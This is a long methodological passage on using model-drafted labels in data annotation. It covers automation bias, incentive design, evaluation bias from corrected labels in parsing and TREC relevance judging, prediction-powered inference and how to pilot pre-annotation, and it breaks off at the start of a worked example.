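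Four of the seven figures were wrong, so each kind of error probably appeared on just one scored table, and the difficulty of that table may explain part of the gap. Participants had even more trouble with the figure for BlackBerry, which was correct. Only 21% accepted it, because recognizing that it was correct required knowing two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity.

The BlackBerry table has a large effect on the results. If each kind of error appeared on one scored table, an overall accuracy of 67% implies that people accepted about a third of the wrong figures and rejected about a third of the right ones. Without the BlackBerry table, they rejected only about a tenth of the right ones. The table may also explain why accuracy rose when people had to supply a value, since anyone who accepted its figure to avoid typing another one got it right.

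At an undercorrection rate of 33% and an overcorrection rate of 10%, these crowdworkers would lower the accuracy of any draft more than about 87% right. This assumes that their rates would stay the same with a better draft, and that they replaced every wrong figure they rejected with the right one.

Beck and colleagues acknowledge that nobody labelled the tables from scratch, so none of these rates measures automation bias. Their experiment only compares ways of asking for corrections.

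### When scepticism helps

Beck and colleagues surveyed 3,187 people about AI and automation, and 1,230 of them took part in the labelling a week or more later. Those more sceptical of AI caught more of the wrong figures and were more accurate overall, even after controlling for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Participants who had not taken the survey, more than half of the total, performed much like those who viewed AI favourably.

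But sceptics also rejected more right figures, and a draft with four wrong figures in seven rewards distrust. The rates in this table are invented to show how the balance can change:

| | Sceptic | Enthusiast |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong draft labels accepted | 25% | 40% |
| Right draft labels rejected | 15% | 8% |
| Final accuracy if four in seven draft labels are wrong | 79.3% | 73.7% |
| Final accuracy if one in 20 is wrong | 84.5% | 90.4% |

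At these rates, the sceptic produces better labels only if more than about 32% of the draft is wrong, so this experiment gives a project with a good draft no reason to recruit sceptics. The project should check both error rates for its own annotators.

The researchers also could not assign attitudes at random, so another trait that sceptics share might explain their results. Beck and colleagues still worry that AI researchers, who tend to think well of AI, may miss errors when they check the output of their own systems.

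### Whether training protects annotators

Less experienced people often seem to follow a draft more, as in the bladder-outlining and breast X-ray experiments. However, such comparisons don't separate how readily people follow the draft from how often they would have been right without it.

To find out whether experts or novices are more easily influenced by a draft, researchers need to measure how each group performs unaided. Suppose that on the items a draft gets wrong, an expert working from scratch would be right 90% of the time and a novice 50%. If both adopt the draft's label on 30% of these items, the expert is right on 63% and the novice on 35%. The novice ends up with more errors and so looks easier to sway, but the draft lowers the expert's accuracy by 27 points and the novice's by only 15.

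Levy and colleagues measured each clinician's competence at marking medical terms, but it did not predict which clinicians would trust bad suggestions or stop looking for unmarked terms. With 18 people, only a correlation of about 0.47 or more would be statistically significant, so competence may still offer some protection. Clinicians who trusted the program's suggested concepts also tended to trust the terms it had marked in advance. This fits the crowd experiment, where willingness to accept a draft seemed to depend partly on the person.

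Training might help most with errors that people miss because they don't understand the rules. A short lesson on purchased electricity might have helped the crowdworkers with the BlackBerry table, while telling them to be more careful would probably have done little.

### Making annotators judge for themselves

Designers have proposed several screens meant to make people think before they accept a draft. Most of these proposals are supported by argument rather than testing, because hardly anyone has compared them with an ordinary correction screen on the same items.

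One option is to show the model's labels only after the annotator has made a first judgement, as in *WhoSaidIt*. An expert later reviewed disagreements with the model and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. The researchers did not test whether showing the model's labels first would have produced worse data.

Research outside labelling supports the idea, including Kunar's cancer-search experiment with delayed marks. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that check software for security flaws, cites findings that people rely less on an AI's advice if they have to decide before seeing it.

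Annotators who label everything before seeing the model's labels save no time. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators judged the sentiment and emotions in short texts, first with a language model's labels and then without. Working without them took about 50% longer and lowered agreement only slightly. If the model's labels would cut the time by a third, requiring a first judgement loses that saving and adds the time needed to look at the labels afterwards. Judging first makes more sense for a sample, or for the items where mistakes matter most.

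An easier change is to make people pick a label from the full list, as *Project Kaleidoscope* does, so that they can't just click "approve". Agreeing and disagreeing then take the same effort, which removes the imbalance that discouraged corrections in the crowd experiment. The designers say this reduces automation bias, but their pilot had eight users, about 40 reviewed outputs and no comparison group. The model's label also stays on the screen. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, people who saw suggestions only as text had to enter every answer themselves, and their labels still moved strongly towards the model's.

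*Project Kaleidoscope* also highlights the passages that bear on each label, which is a kind of explanation. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can make people rely too much on an AI, but they reduce overreliance when they make checking its answer easier than doing the task alone. In the emissions task, highlighting the cell that a figure came from would help an annotator spot a wrong year quickly, but it would do much less for one who did not understand the rules.

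### Showing two conflicting drafts

*Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) gives annotators two drafts instead of one. Two models transcribed each entry in a set of French medical directories from 1887 to 1906. If they agreed on a field, such as a doctor's name or address, their answer went straight into the dataset. If they differed, a person saw the page and both answers, with the differing characters highlighted. Another pair of models and another person repeated the process, and a final reviewer settled any remaining differences.

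Yi argues that this reduces anchoring because the annotator has no single suggestion to accept. The test covered one page of 380 fields, which people had also transcribed without a model. One annotator had to deal with 18% of the fields and the other with 26%. The individual models got between 4.4% and 14.1% of the words wrong, compared with 0.3% in the final transcription. This is a good result for little human work, but the test didn't include annotators correcting one draft of the same page for comparison, so it doesn't show whether anchoring was reduced.

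One surviving error suggests that two drafts can still limit what people consider. The name Taibout was split by a hyphen at the end of a line. Both models in the first pair read it as "Taitbout", so no one checked it. In the second pair, one model gave "Taitbout" and the other "Taihout". The annotator could see the page but still chose "Taitbout".

The method also depends on the models making different mistakes. If two models err independently on 8.7% and 4.4% of fields, both are wrong on fewer than 0.4%. Extending this calculation to the second pair gives a final error rate below 1 in 25,000, but two of the 380 fields were wrong. The calculation leaves out human mistakes, and faint or broken print had caused errors by both models and people. For the full dataset of 13,595 fields, Yi had people check 60 of the answers on which the models agreed. They found no errors, but with a sample of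 that size, the error rate could still be up to about 5%.

### Sending only doubtful items to people

A project can also accept a model's high-confidence labels and have people label the rest. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how TikTok does this for videos that may break its rules. The system accepts the model's label if the estimated probability of a violation is very high or very low. Otherwise a person labels the video. If that person's label differs from the model's, a second person decides between them.

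The company defined its saving as the largest share of videos it could leave to the model while keeping the labels at least as good as those made by people alone. Human work fell by 27% for sexually suggestive content, 52% for clickbait and 85% for inappropriate advertising. Of these remedies, this one has the best evidence from real labelling work, but that evidence covers the amount of human work and the final quality, not whether people check more carefully. The quality standard was modest for sexually suggestive content, where the human labels had an F1 score of 0.73.

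Chen and colleagues decided against using several models because a second or third model often gave the same label as the first. Yi's models came from four different companies, which may have made their errors more varied, but the Taibout case shows that they could still fail together.

Sending annotators only doubtful items increases the share of errors among the items they review, but leaves errors in the rest uncorrected. Suppose 10% of the labels in a draft are wrong, and annotators review the 30% the model is least certain about. If a quarter of those are wrong, they contain 7.5 of the 10 percentage points of error. Annotators then see an error in one item in four instead of one in ten, which may keep them alert. The other 2.5 points are in labels nobody checks. If annotators also accept a third of the errors they see, another 2.5 points remain and the final error rate is 5%, before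 counting any correct labels they change to wrong ones.

Tests of these systems often leave out that last step. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) compares methods for choosing which of a language model's labels to check, on four labelling tasks. The better methods needed fewer checks, and their guarantees on the error rate hold even if the model's confidence scores are unreliable. But the test replaced every checked label with the reference label, as if annotators never missed an error.

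The saving also depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong, which can be far from true for systematic errors. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examined 400,000 labelled documents, many of them mislabelled in the same way because no one had defined the boundaries between categories. A model trained on those labels learned the mistaken convention and applied it with high confidence. A system that sent only low-confidence items to people would have missed these errors.

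Small checks can make a model's confident decisions look more reliable than they are. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), experts reviewed a language model's decisions about details from clinical trial plans. They upheld 35 of the 40 in which it was least confident and all 24 in a random sample of the others. If confidence made no difference, the random sample would still have contained none of the five errors about 9% of the time. Finding no errors in 24 decisions is also compatible with an error rate of up to about 12% among the more confident decisions. TikTok is more cautious, since its quality staff sample automatically accepted labels at the same rate as human ones.

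### Pay for finding rare errors

Very little evidence exists on how annotators' pay and workload change when a platform moves them from labelling to reviewing. Studies of ordinary labelling have found mixed results on whether bonuses help, and Beck and colleagues cite research in which higher fixed pay did not consistently improve labels either.

Paying by the item can reward annotators for checking drafts less carefully. In the earlier example, an item takes 10 seconds from scratch and 5.2 seconds with a draft that is 90% right. A platform that pays by the item and wants to keep earnings at £12 an hour would cut its rate from about 3.3p to 1.7p per item. An annotator who then spends two seconds reading each item instead of four earns about £19.50 an hour. Most of the barely read labels are right anyway, so an ordinary accuracy check may not reveal the difference.

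Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, turn this problem into a mathematical model. Let *p* be the share of draft labels that are wrong and *e* the annotator's effort, from 0 to 1. In their simplest example, *e* is also the share of errors the annotator catches, and the effort costs the annotator *e*²/2. If the project pays *R* for every right label, a little more effort raises expected pay in proportion to *R* · *p*, and the annotator does best by choosing

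*e* = *R* · *p*

Careful checking costs more when the draft is better. To get someone to catch half the errors, the project has to pay 5 units per correct label when 10% of the draft is wrong, and 50 units when 1% is wrong. Yin and colleagues prove that no payment rule based only on accuracy avoids this, because the pay needed always grows without limit as the draft's error rate approaches zero.

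Their solution is to plant errors in a share *ρ* of the items and pay a bonus *b* for each one the annotator corrects. The best choice of effort is then

*e* = *ρ* · *b*

and the draft's own error rate no longer matters. With planted errors in 5% of items and a bonus of 10 units, the annotator again catches half of the errors. The average bonus is 0.05 × 0.5 × 10, or 0.25 units per item, whether the draft is 90% or 99% right. The project can make the planted errors by altering good draft labels or by reusing mistakes that annotators caught earlier.

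The model assumes that annotators know the rates, respond to money in this precise way and can't recognise a planted error. It also assumes that full effort catches every error. The crowd experiment casts doubt on the last assumption, because people missed most of the broken rules even though their time on the task suggests many were trying. The experiment is not a fair test of the payment scheme, because its small bonus rewarded overall accuracy and went only to the top tenth.

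### Concentration, satisfaction and boredom

Fort and Sagot's two annotators felt that they concentrated less when given pre-computed annotations. Few researchers have asked about this in labelling studies, and the larger experiments on motivation used writing tasks.

Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, had 285 students write a story alone and then another with ChatGPT. One group could only confirm or reject the program's output. Others planned the story themselves or worked with the program throughout. Students who only confirmed took about as long as those who worked with the program throughout, but they were less satisfied and their stories improved less. Reviewing labels resembles the confirming role, though an annotator who can edit a draft has more control than those students did. Someone checking part-of-speech tags may also care less about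 creative control than someone writing a story.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human’s intrinsic motivation*, studied how people work alone after using AI. In four online experiments, 3,562 people did tasks such as drafting an email or a performance review. Those who had AI help did better on the first task, but not on the next one, which they did alone. On that second task they felt more in control, but also less motivated and more bored. Fortune (2025) reported that motivation fell 11% and boredom rose 20%.

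If annotators react in the same way, the order of the work could distort a comparison. If people correct drafts in the morning and label from scratch in the afternoon, they may be bored when they label from scratch, which would make the draft look more helpful than it is. Practice would have the opposite effect. Using a separate group that never sees a draft would avoid the boredom that comes from losing the draft.

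## Training and scoring models on corrected labels

Errors left in the labels affect training and scoring differently. Training can still work with some wrong labels if the errors follow no pattern. Scoring is more easily distorted, because labels biased towards one model's output inflate the scores of that model and of others that make similar mistakes.

### How leftover errors affect each use

If annotators correct a tagger's draft and leave 5% of the tags wrong, the effect on a model trained on those tags depends on where the errors fall. If they follow no pattern, most examples of each kind of word still have the right tag, and a model that sees many examples can learn the right rule. But the errors might all be past participles that the tagger marked as adjectives, a mistake that Fort and Sagot's experienced annotator tended to leave uncorrected. The model may then see more wrong tags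 than right ones for these words and learn the tagger's mistake.

There is little direct evidence on how training on corrected labels affects models. Marzahl and colleagues trained a cell classifier on labels that annotators had made with the help of pre-computed annotations. The classifier did well, but the researchers had balanced the errors they deliberately added to those annotations.

For scoring, suppose models A and B are each right on 90 of 100 items. A supplies the draft, and the annotators correct six of its ten mistakes and leave four. The table shows how the models score against the corrected labels, depending on whether B makes the same mistakes as A:

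| | Model A | Model B, if it gets those four items right | Model B, if it repeats three of the four mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy against corrected labels | 94% | 86% | 92% |

A always gains points, because each surviving mistake counts as a right answer. B loses a point for each of the four items it gets right and gains one for each mistake it repeats.

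### Two parsers and three sets of reference labels

Berzak and colleagues measured both effects with two parsers, programs that analyse the grammar of a sentence. They used 360 sentences, about 7,000 words, from essays by learners of English. The annotators were five MIT students with two months of training and several months of experience annotating similar texts.

For each sentence, the researchers randomly assigned the students to five jobs. One student labelled the grammar from scratch, and another reviewed that work. Two others each corrected the output of a different parser, Turbo or RBG. The remaining student later judged the results. Reviewers did not know whether a person or a program had produced the labels, and they had to mark every word as approved or corrected so that they could not skip any.

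This produced three sets of reference labels for the same sentences. The table gives each parser's labelled attachment score, which counts words with the right head and relation:

| Reference labels | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Human-made | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Corrected from Turbo's output | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| Corrected from RBG's output | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The parsers tied on the human-made labels, but each scored clearly higher than the other on labels corrected from its own output. A researcher with only one of the corrected sets would have concluded that the parser that supplied the draft was better.

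On average, a parser scored 6.3 points higher on labels corrected from its own output than on human-made labels. About 3.9 of these points are specific to the parser that produced the draft, since the other parser scored that much lower on the same labels. The remaining 2.5 points are shared, because each parser also scored higher on labels corrected from the other's output than on human-made ones. Using a different parser for the draft would therefore remove the tested parser's advantage, but its score would still be higher than on human-made labels.

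The shared gain probably reflects tendencies the two parsers had in common. The researchers had trained both on the same collection of web text, and the parsers' outputs matched each other on 87% of words, more than either matched the human-made labels. Some of the shared gain may also reflect real accuracy, if the parsers were right where the human-made labels were wrong.

Effects of this size can easily exceed real differences between parsers. Berzak and colleagues cite two leading parsers of the time that scored 94.26 and 94.61 for picking the right head on a standard newspaper test. The parser-specific effect in their experiment averaged 2.63 points on the same measure, more than seven times the gap between those two parsers.

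### Whether the human-made labels were better

Berzak and colleagues also argue that correcting parser output can produce worse labels, contrary to the Penn Treebank result. The fifth student ranked the competing labels where the sets differed, without knowing where the labels came from. The table shows how often the judges preferred the human-made label. Its last three rows cover cases where a reviewer had approved a parser's label that differed from the human-made one.

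| Human-made label compared with | Part of speech | Head | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels corrected from Turbo | 64% | 64% | 62% |
| Labels corrected from RBG | 57% | 61% | 58% |
| Approved label that only Turbo proposed | 85% | 79% | 81% |
| Approved label that only RBG proposed | 74% | 78% | 78% |
| Approved label that both parsers proposed | 52% | 58% | 52% |

The judges preferred the human-made labels overall, but the net advantage was less than 2% of all words. The human-made and corrected Turbo-based sets disagreed on the heads of 444 words. The judges preferred the human-made head for 64% of these, or about 284 words, and the Turbo-based head for about 160, a difference of about 124 words.

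The human-made labels also had an extra human pass, since one student produced them and another reviewed them, while only one student worked on each parser's output. The reviewers changed just under 3% of the heads, or up to 200 words. If most of those changes were improvements, the second pass could account for the whole advantage.

The Penn Treebank experiment favoured correction, and Mikulová and colleagues found little difference between correcting a draft and annotating from scratch, but both gave each method only one pass. Their results are compatible with those of Berzak and colleagues if one pass over a good draft is at least as good as one pass from scratch, and a second person improves the labels further. Berzak and colleagues could have tested this by having the corrected labels reviewed again, or by having the judges rank the human annotations before review.

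The strongest sign of harm is that judges usually rejected labels that only one parser had proposed. Reviewers had approved these labels even though the other parser and another student's finished work both differed from them. The labels were therefore unusually likely to be wrong, so their rejection rate is weak evidence about corrected labels in general. When both parsers had proposed a label, the judges barely preferred the human-made alternative, and only the result for heads was statistically significant.

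Berzak and colleagues therefore suggest that annotators review the labels on which several parsers agree and annotate the other words from scratch. With these two parsers, that would be about one word in eight. The researchers did not test this method. It should remove most of the parser-specific effect, but the shared effect would remain because annotators would still start from the parsers' common answers. The method may suit training data better than a test set meant to compare parsers with people.

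Labels that are better on average can still produce misleading scores. Two sets of labels with the same number of errors can rank the parsers differently if the errors in one set match a particular parser's mistakes.

### Judging search results with a language model's help

The same problem arises on a larger scale in evaluating search engines. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares search systems by having trained assessors judge how relevant the retrieved passages are. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) tested different ways of using a model in this judging. The study used 77 sets of search results from 19 teams and UMBRELA, a tool that asks GPT-4o to grade a passage from 0 to 3.

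For 27 search topics, assessors judged every passage from scratch. For another 29, they judged only passages that UMBRELA had not graded as irrelevant, without seeing its grades. For 30 more, they judged passages filtered the same way, but also saw the grades and corrected those they disagreed with. UMBRELA also graded passages for all 301 topics on its own. The filter cut the number of passages to judge by about 40%.

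The researchers then compared the ranking of systems under each set of human labels with the ranking under UMBRELA's labels. They used Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1. The figures below use a score that rewards systems for placing relevant passages near the top of the first 20 results:

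| What the assessors saw | τ for the overall ranking | Average τ within a topic |
|---|---|---|
| All passages, no grades | 0.890 | 0.553 |
| Filtered passages, no grades | 0.885 | 0.616 |
| Filtered passages with grades | 0.867 | 0.718 |

Within topics, the human rankings were closest to the model's when assessors could see its grades. Filtering alone can raise agreement, because both sets of labels treat the discarded passages as irrelevant. Seeing the grades may also have anchored the assessors, which would explain the further rise from 0.616 to 0.718. But each condition used different topics, and the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the evidence is only suggestive.

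The overall ranking, based on scores averaged over all topics, did not move closer to the model's. The assessors also did more than approve the grades, lowering 182 passages from the top grade to the one below and raising 75 from grade 1 to the top.

Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that automatic labels can replace manual ones for ranking systems in this kind of evaluation, and that paying people to correct the model brings no obvious benefit. The evidence on correction is weak because the manual and corrected labels covered different topics, and even perfect labels could rank systems differently on different topics. The researchers also did not have two people judge the same topic independently, so they could not say how much more the model disagreed with the assessors than people ordinarily disagree with each other.

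### Agreement among the best systems

Agreement can be high over all 77 entries but much lower among the best ones, since weak systems are easy to tell apart. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, recalculated τ for the top 20 systems and got 0.51, which means that the rankings from human and automatic labels disagree on the order of about 24% of pairs of these systems. Agreement on the top systems matters most to researchers, who usually want to know whether a new system beats the best existing ones.

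One entry was designed to exploit the automatic labels. Its makers gathered results from 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade them, and sorted them mainly by those grades. The entry came fifth under the automatic labels and 28th under the manual ones.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated every team using UMBRELA to reorder its results. The systems generally improved by the human labels. But twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 by UMBRELA's labels and only 0.68 to 0.72 by the human labels. The τ between the two rankings fell to 0.44 among the top 20 systems and to −0.40 among the top five, where the two sets of labels put most pairs of systems in opposite orders.

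Automatic labelling is equivalent to pre-annotation in which assessors accept every draft label. Human correction should reduce the inflation, but some will remain wherever assessors leave the model's errors uncorrected.

Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, report that language-model judges also favour search systems built on other language models. They compared such systems with artificial rankings, made by sorting passages by their human labels, sometimes with deliberate mistakes. On the 2019 test collection, the ranking without mistakes scored 0.892 when the human labels were used for scoring, and the best model-based system scored 0.747. When one of the Gemini models was the judge, the ranking scored 0.864 and the system scored 0.947.

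The reversal is weaker evidence of favouritism than it looks. A ranking sorted by one set of human labels has an unfair advantage when it is scored with those same labels, and it would probably lose some of that advantage under a second human assessor too. Scoring with the same Gemini judge also raised BM25, an older method based on matching words, from 0.506 to 0.712, about as many points as the model-based systems gained. The judge was clearly lenient towards all the systems, but this does not rule out favouritism, because the model-based systems had less room to rise.

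### Later TREC evaluations

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), a companion study, provides the clearest evidence of what happens when assessors correct a model's labels. NIST assessors judged whether a cited passage fully, partly or not at all supported a sentence in a machine-written answer. Assessors working from scratch gave the same label as GPT-4o in 56% of 6,742 cases, while those who saw its label gave the same one in 72% of 4,165 cases. The two conditions again covered different topics. If the topics were equally hard, assessors would produce this rise by adopting GPT-4o's label on about 36% of items and judging the rest for themselves.

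The assessors may have been right to move towards the model. Without seeing either answer, a new judge reviewed 537 cases in which an assessor and GPT-4o had disagreed. For cases that assessors had labelled from scratch, the judge matched GPT-4o 51% of the time and the assessor 31%. For cases in which assessors had corrected a draft label, the figures were 52% and 37%. Some assessors had overlooked supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage, and a draft label could have prompted them to find it.

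That is one judge's opinion of a sample of disagreements, and it leaves out every case where an assessor accepted a wrong label. Llama 3.1, another language model, also agreed with GPT-4o much more than with the assessors. Like the two parsers, the models may have shared biases, so a second model's agreement is weaker evidence than a second person's.

*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes the following year's evaluation, in which assessors and a group of newer models labelled passages for 22 longer search requests. The overall rankings of systems based on the two sets of labels again agreed well. But when research teams submitted their own automatic relevance labels, even the best submissions matched the assessors on only 30% to 34% of passages, on a five-point scale. Labels that rank systems much as people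 would can therefore still be a poor substitute for individual human labels, for example as training data.

The human scoring in that evaluation also relied on model drafts. Assessors scored the systems' written answers against lists of key facts that a good answer should contain. Models had written these lists, and assessors had edited them. Even the most manual of the three scoring methods used the edited lists, so its close agreement with automatic scoring does not show how well automatic scoring matches fully independent human work.

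Another TREC evaluation relied more on automation. According to *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track* (2026), the organisers had planned for NIST assessors to label models' answers, but instead used a language model to compare each answer with a known correct one. NIST assessors still wrote the test questions, choosing ones that three particular language models answered badly.

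### Combining an independent human sample with machine labels

A project can combine a few independent labels with many that are biased towards a model's output. It can have people label a random sample from scratch, measure how far the model-influenced labels are off on that sample, and use that error to correct the total for the full dataset. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference.

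Suppose a project measures a model's accuracy against 10,000 corrected labels, and the model matches 92% of them. Annotators who have never seen the draft then label a random 400 of the same items. On those 400, the model matches 372 of the corrected labels (93%) but only 348 of the independent ones (87%). The corrected labels therefore overstate the model's accuracy by about 6 points, and the estimate of its true accuracy on the full set is 92 − 6, or 86%.

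In general, let *g* be 1 if the model matches an item's corrected label and 0 if it does not, and let *y* be the same for the independent label. The estimate is

accuracy = (average of *g* over all items) + (average of *y* − *g* over the sample)

Because the sample is random, its average error is an unbiased estimate of the error in the whole collection, however strongly the corrected labels lean towards the model. The project could report the 87% from the sample alone, but combining the sample with the corrected labels can be more precise. If *y* and *g* differ on 32 of the 400 items, the combined estimate has a margin of error of about 2.7 points, compared with 3.3 for the sample alone. Without the corrected labels, the project would need roughly 590 independent labels for the same precision.

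The gain depends on how often *y* and *g* differ. If the gap were still 6 points but *y* and *g* differed on more than about 12% of the sample, adding the corrected labels would make this simple estimate less precise than using the human sample alone.

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) applies the method to search results. Adding a language model's judgements to 30 human annotations reduced the standard error of one measure from 4.45 to 3.50, about what 48 human annotations alone would be expected to give. In a working system, the method used 100 human labels to pick the best of three versions, and a live test confirmed the choice. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the idea to ranking language models when researchers use earlier results to choose which comparisons people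 make next.

The model's labels are more useful if the project keeps the probabilities behind them. Suppose a model gives one sentence a 55% chance of being opinion and another a 95% chance. If the project stores only the likelier label, it records both as 1, meaning opinion. If a person then labels the first sentence factual, or 0, the correction is −1 with the stored label but only −0.55 with the probability. Smaller corrections generally vary less from item to item, which makes the final estimate more precise.

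Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, compared probabilities with single labels from three language models on news sentences, online comments and protest reports. They used both to estimate how the frequency of a label varied, for example between centrist and partisan news. Without human labels, probabilities gave more accurate estimates in only five of nine comparisons. When a sample of human labels was used to correct the estimates, probabilities were more accurate in all nine, reducing the typical error by 3.4% to 20.8%.

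For hate speech, using the simple correction to combine human labels with a model's single labels gave typical errors of 5.7 to 6.3 percentage points, compared with 5.2 for the human labels alone. Wang and Li also tried a version that first estimates from the human sample how well the model's output predicts a human label, and it had lower errors than the human labels alone in all nine comparisons. Using the model's probabilities instead of its single labels in this version reduced the error by a further 0.6% to 4.1%. At small sample sizes, that reduction was equivalent to needing about 6% to 12% fewer human labels for news and protests, but the saving was smaller for hate speech and almost zero with one of the models.

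All of these methods require a random sample, or at least one in which the project knows each item's chance of selection. The TREC assessors chose topics that interested them, so their 27 manual topics could not safely correct the automatic labels for all 301. The annotators must also label without seeing the draft. If they see it and leave some of its errors uncorrected, *y* is biased in the same direction as *g*, the measured gap shrinks, and the estimate stays too high. As Wang and Li note, the method cannot correct systematic errors that the human reference labels share.

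## Testing pre-annotation in a pilot before a project adopts it

Pathology experts kept most of the false dividing-cell labels in their drafts, while clinicians accepted few wrong medical concepts. Because these results differ so much, a project cannot rely on error rates from a published study. It can measure them in a pilot with its own annotators and items and the program that will supply the drafts.

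Much of the method for testing pre-annotation comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates programs that mark suspicious areas on scans, and its *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) describes how to test whether the marks help doctors read them. Reading a scan for a patient differs from labelling data, but a pre-annotation pilot also compares people's work with and without a machine's marks.

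### Setting up the comparison

Before the pilot begins, the team writes down what it will measure, when a label counts as correct, and what result would lead it to adopt pre-annotation. Otherwise the team can pick whichever measure favours pre-annotation, and conclude that it works because total errors fell even though missed objects doubled. The FDA likewise recommends fixing the scoring rules before a study begins.

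Next, at least two people create the reference labels by separately labeling a random sample of items from scratch and then settling their differences. If they saw the draft, its mistakes could enter the reference, and the corrected labels would look more accurate than they are. They should not also be annotators in the pilot, because their work would then be scored partly against their own opinions. The sample should be random because drafts may help more, or less, on difficult items than on easy ones. The FDA advises against adding cases chosen by how well the program performs on them.

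The project then divides the items and annotators so that everyone works both ways but nobody sees an item twice. The pairs in the Czech experiment by Mikulová and colleagues worked this way, and the researchers had matched them for experience. With eight annotators and two sets of items, the plan could be:

| Annotators | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Set A from scratch | Set B with the draft |
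| 3 and 4 | Set B with the draft | Set A from scratch |
| 5 and 6 | Set B from scratch | Set A with the draft |
| 7 and 8 | Set A with the draft | Set B from scratch |

Annotators 1 to 4 divide each set among themselves, as do annotators 5 to 8, so each item gets one label made from scratch and one made with the draft. Everyone works both ways and nobody labels the same item twice, so the team will not mistake an annotator's speed, care or memory of an item for an effect of the draft.

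The FDA also accepts designs where everyone reads every case both with and without the machine's marks, at least four weeks apart. This gives more precise results from the same number of cases, which matters if reference labels are expensive, but people may still remember some cases. A quicker design shows people the machine's marks straight after they have judged a case alone. The FDA warns that they may then try less hard on the first judgement because they know help is coming. To counter this, it suggests withholding the marks on a random share of cases and telling people which ones only after the first judgement.

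Half of the annotators in the table start with the draft and half start without it. Otherwise, the team could mistake the effects of practice, tiredness or harder items for an effect of the draft. In the drug-interaction study by Hochheiser and colleagues, for example, unaided F1 scores were 0.06 to 0.26 lower in the last stage than in the first.

### Planting errors and timing the work

The team then plants errors in some of the drafts, covering every type of mistake the program makes. Otherwise, the team might see accurate finished labels and conclude that annotators check carefully, when the drafts may already have been accurate.

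Each type of error needs its own catch rate, because a combined rate can hide differences between types. In the stage with the fullest pre-annotations, Hochheiser and colleagues' program proposed 93 false interactions and missed 109 real ones. Participants removed at least 92% of the false interactions but restored only 46% to 61% of the missing ones.

The planted errors should resemble the program's real errors. If the program usually misses small, half-hidden objects, deleting the mark from a large, obvious object tests very little. The team can also use the reference labels to find the program's own mistakes in the pilot items, then compare how often annotators catch each kind. If they catch 80% of the planted errors and 50% of the real ones, the planted errors are too easy. The labels made from scratch show how often people get the same items wrong without a draft, so the team can distinguish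 automation bias from ordinary difficulty.

Planting too many errors can change the behaviour the pilot is meant to measure, because annotators who keep finding mistakes may become more alert than they would be in production. The FDA describes a similar problem in studies with unusually many diseased patients, where readers may notice the high proportion and read differently.

Finally, the software should record the time each person spends on each item, including reading and any later review. The team should exclude items with planted errors when calculating the time saved, because annotators spend extra time fixing mistakes that production drafts would not contain.

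The two conditions in a pilot should also differ only in whether annotators get a draft. Mikulová and colleagues projected that labelling two million words of Czech would take about 5,400 hours from scratch and 3,400 with drafts, a saving of 2,000 hours. But the lower estimate also assumed that annotators had automatic checks and an existing analysis of each sentence's meaning. The study's recorded times imply that annotators with both aids but no draft would need about 4,700 hours, so the draft itself saves about 1,300.

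### How many planted errors a pilot needs

To estimate an undercorrection rate *u* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, a pilot needs about

*n* = 1.96² · *u*(1 − *u*) / *d*²

errors. If annotators leave about 30% of errors in place and the project wants to know this rate to within 5 points, *n* is 1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.05², or about 323. Other rates and margins give:

| Undercorrection rate | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 3 points |
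|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35 | 139 | 385 |
| 30% | 81 | 323 | 897 |
| 50% | 97 | 385 | 1,068 |

These numbers apply to each type of error separately, so three types with rates near 30% need 969 errors in total for a margin of 5 points, or 243 for a margin of 10. The program's own mistakes count towards the total if the reference labels reveal them.

The formula assumes that every error is an independent test. In practice, a careless annotator misses many errors and a blurred image hides several at once. If each annotator meets *m* errors, the required number grows by a factor of

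1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *ρ* runs from 0, if annotators do not differ, to 1, if each catches either everything or nothing. With 21 errors per annotator and *ρ* at 0.05, the factor is 2, and the pilot needs 646 errors instead of 323. That would take about 31 annotators. With only eight, and the same *ρ*, the margin could never fall below about 7 points, however many errors the team planted.

This limit matters if the project will hire other people later. If the same eight annotators will label the whole dataset, the team only needs to know how these eight perform, and differences between them matter much less. Clustering within images is a problem in either case. The FDA recommends confidence intervals that account for variation among readers and among cases.

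### A worked project

In a hypothetical example, a project wants to mark every animal and its species in 10,000 aerial photographs containing about 50,000 animals. A program can draft the annotations. Before the pilot, the team decides to adopt the drafts only if they save at least a fifth of the hours and leave no more missed animals than labelling from scratch.

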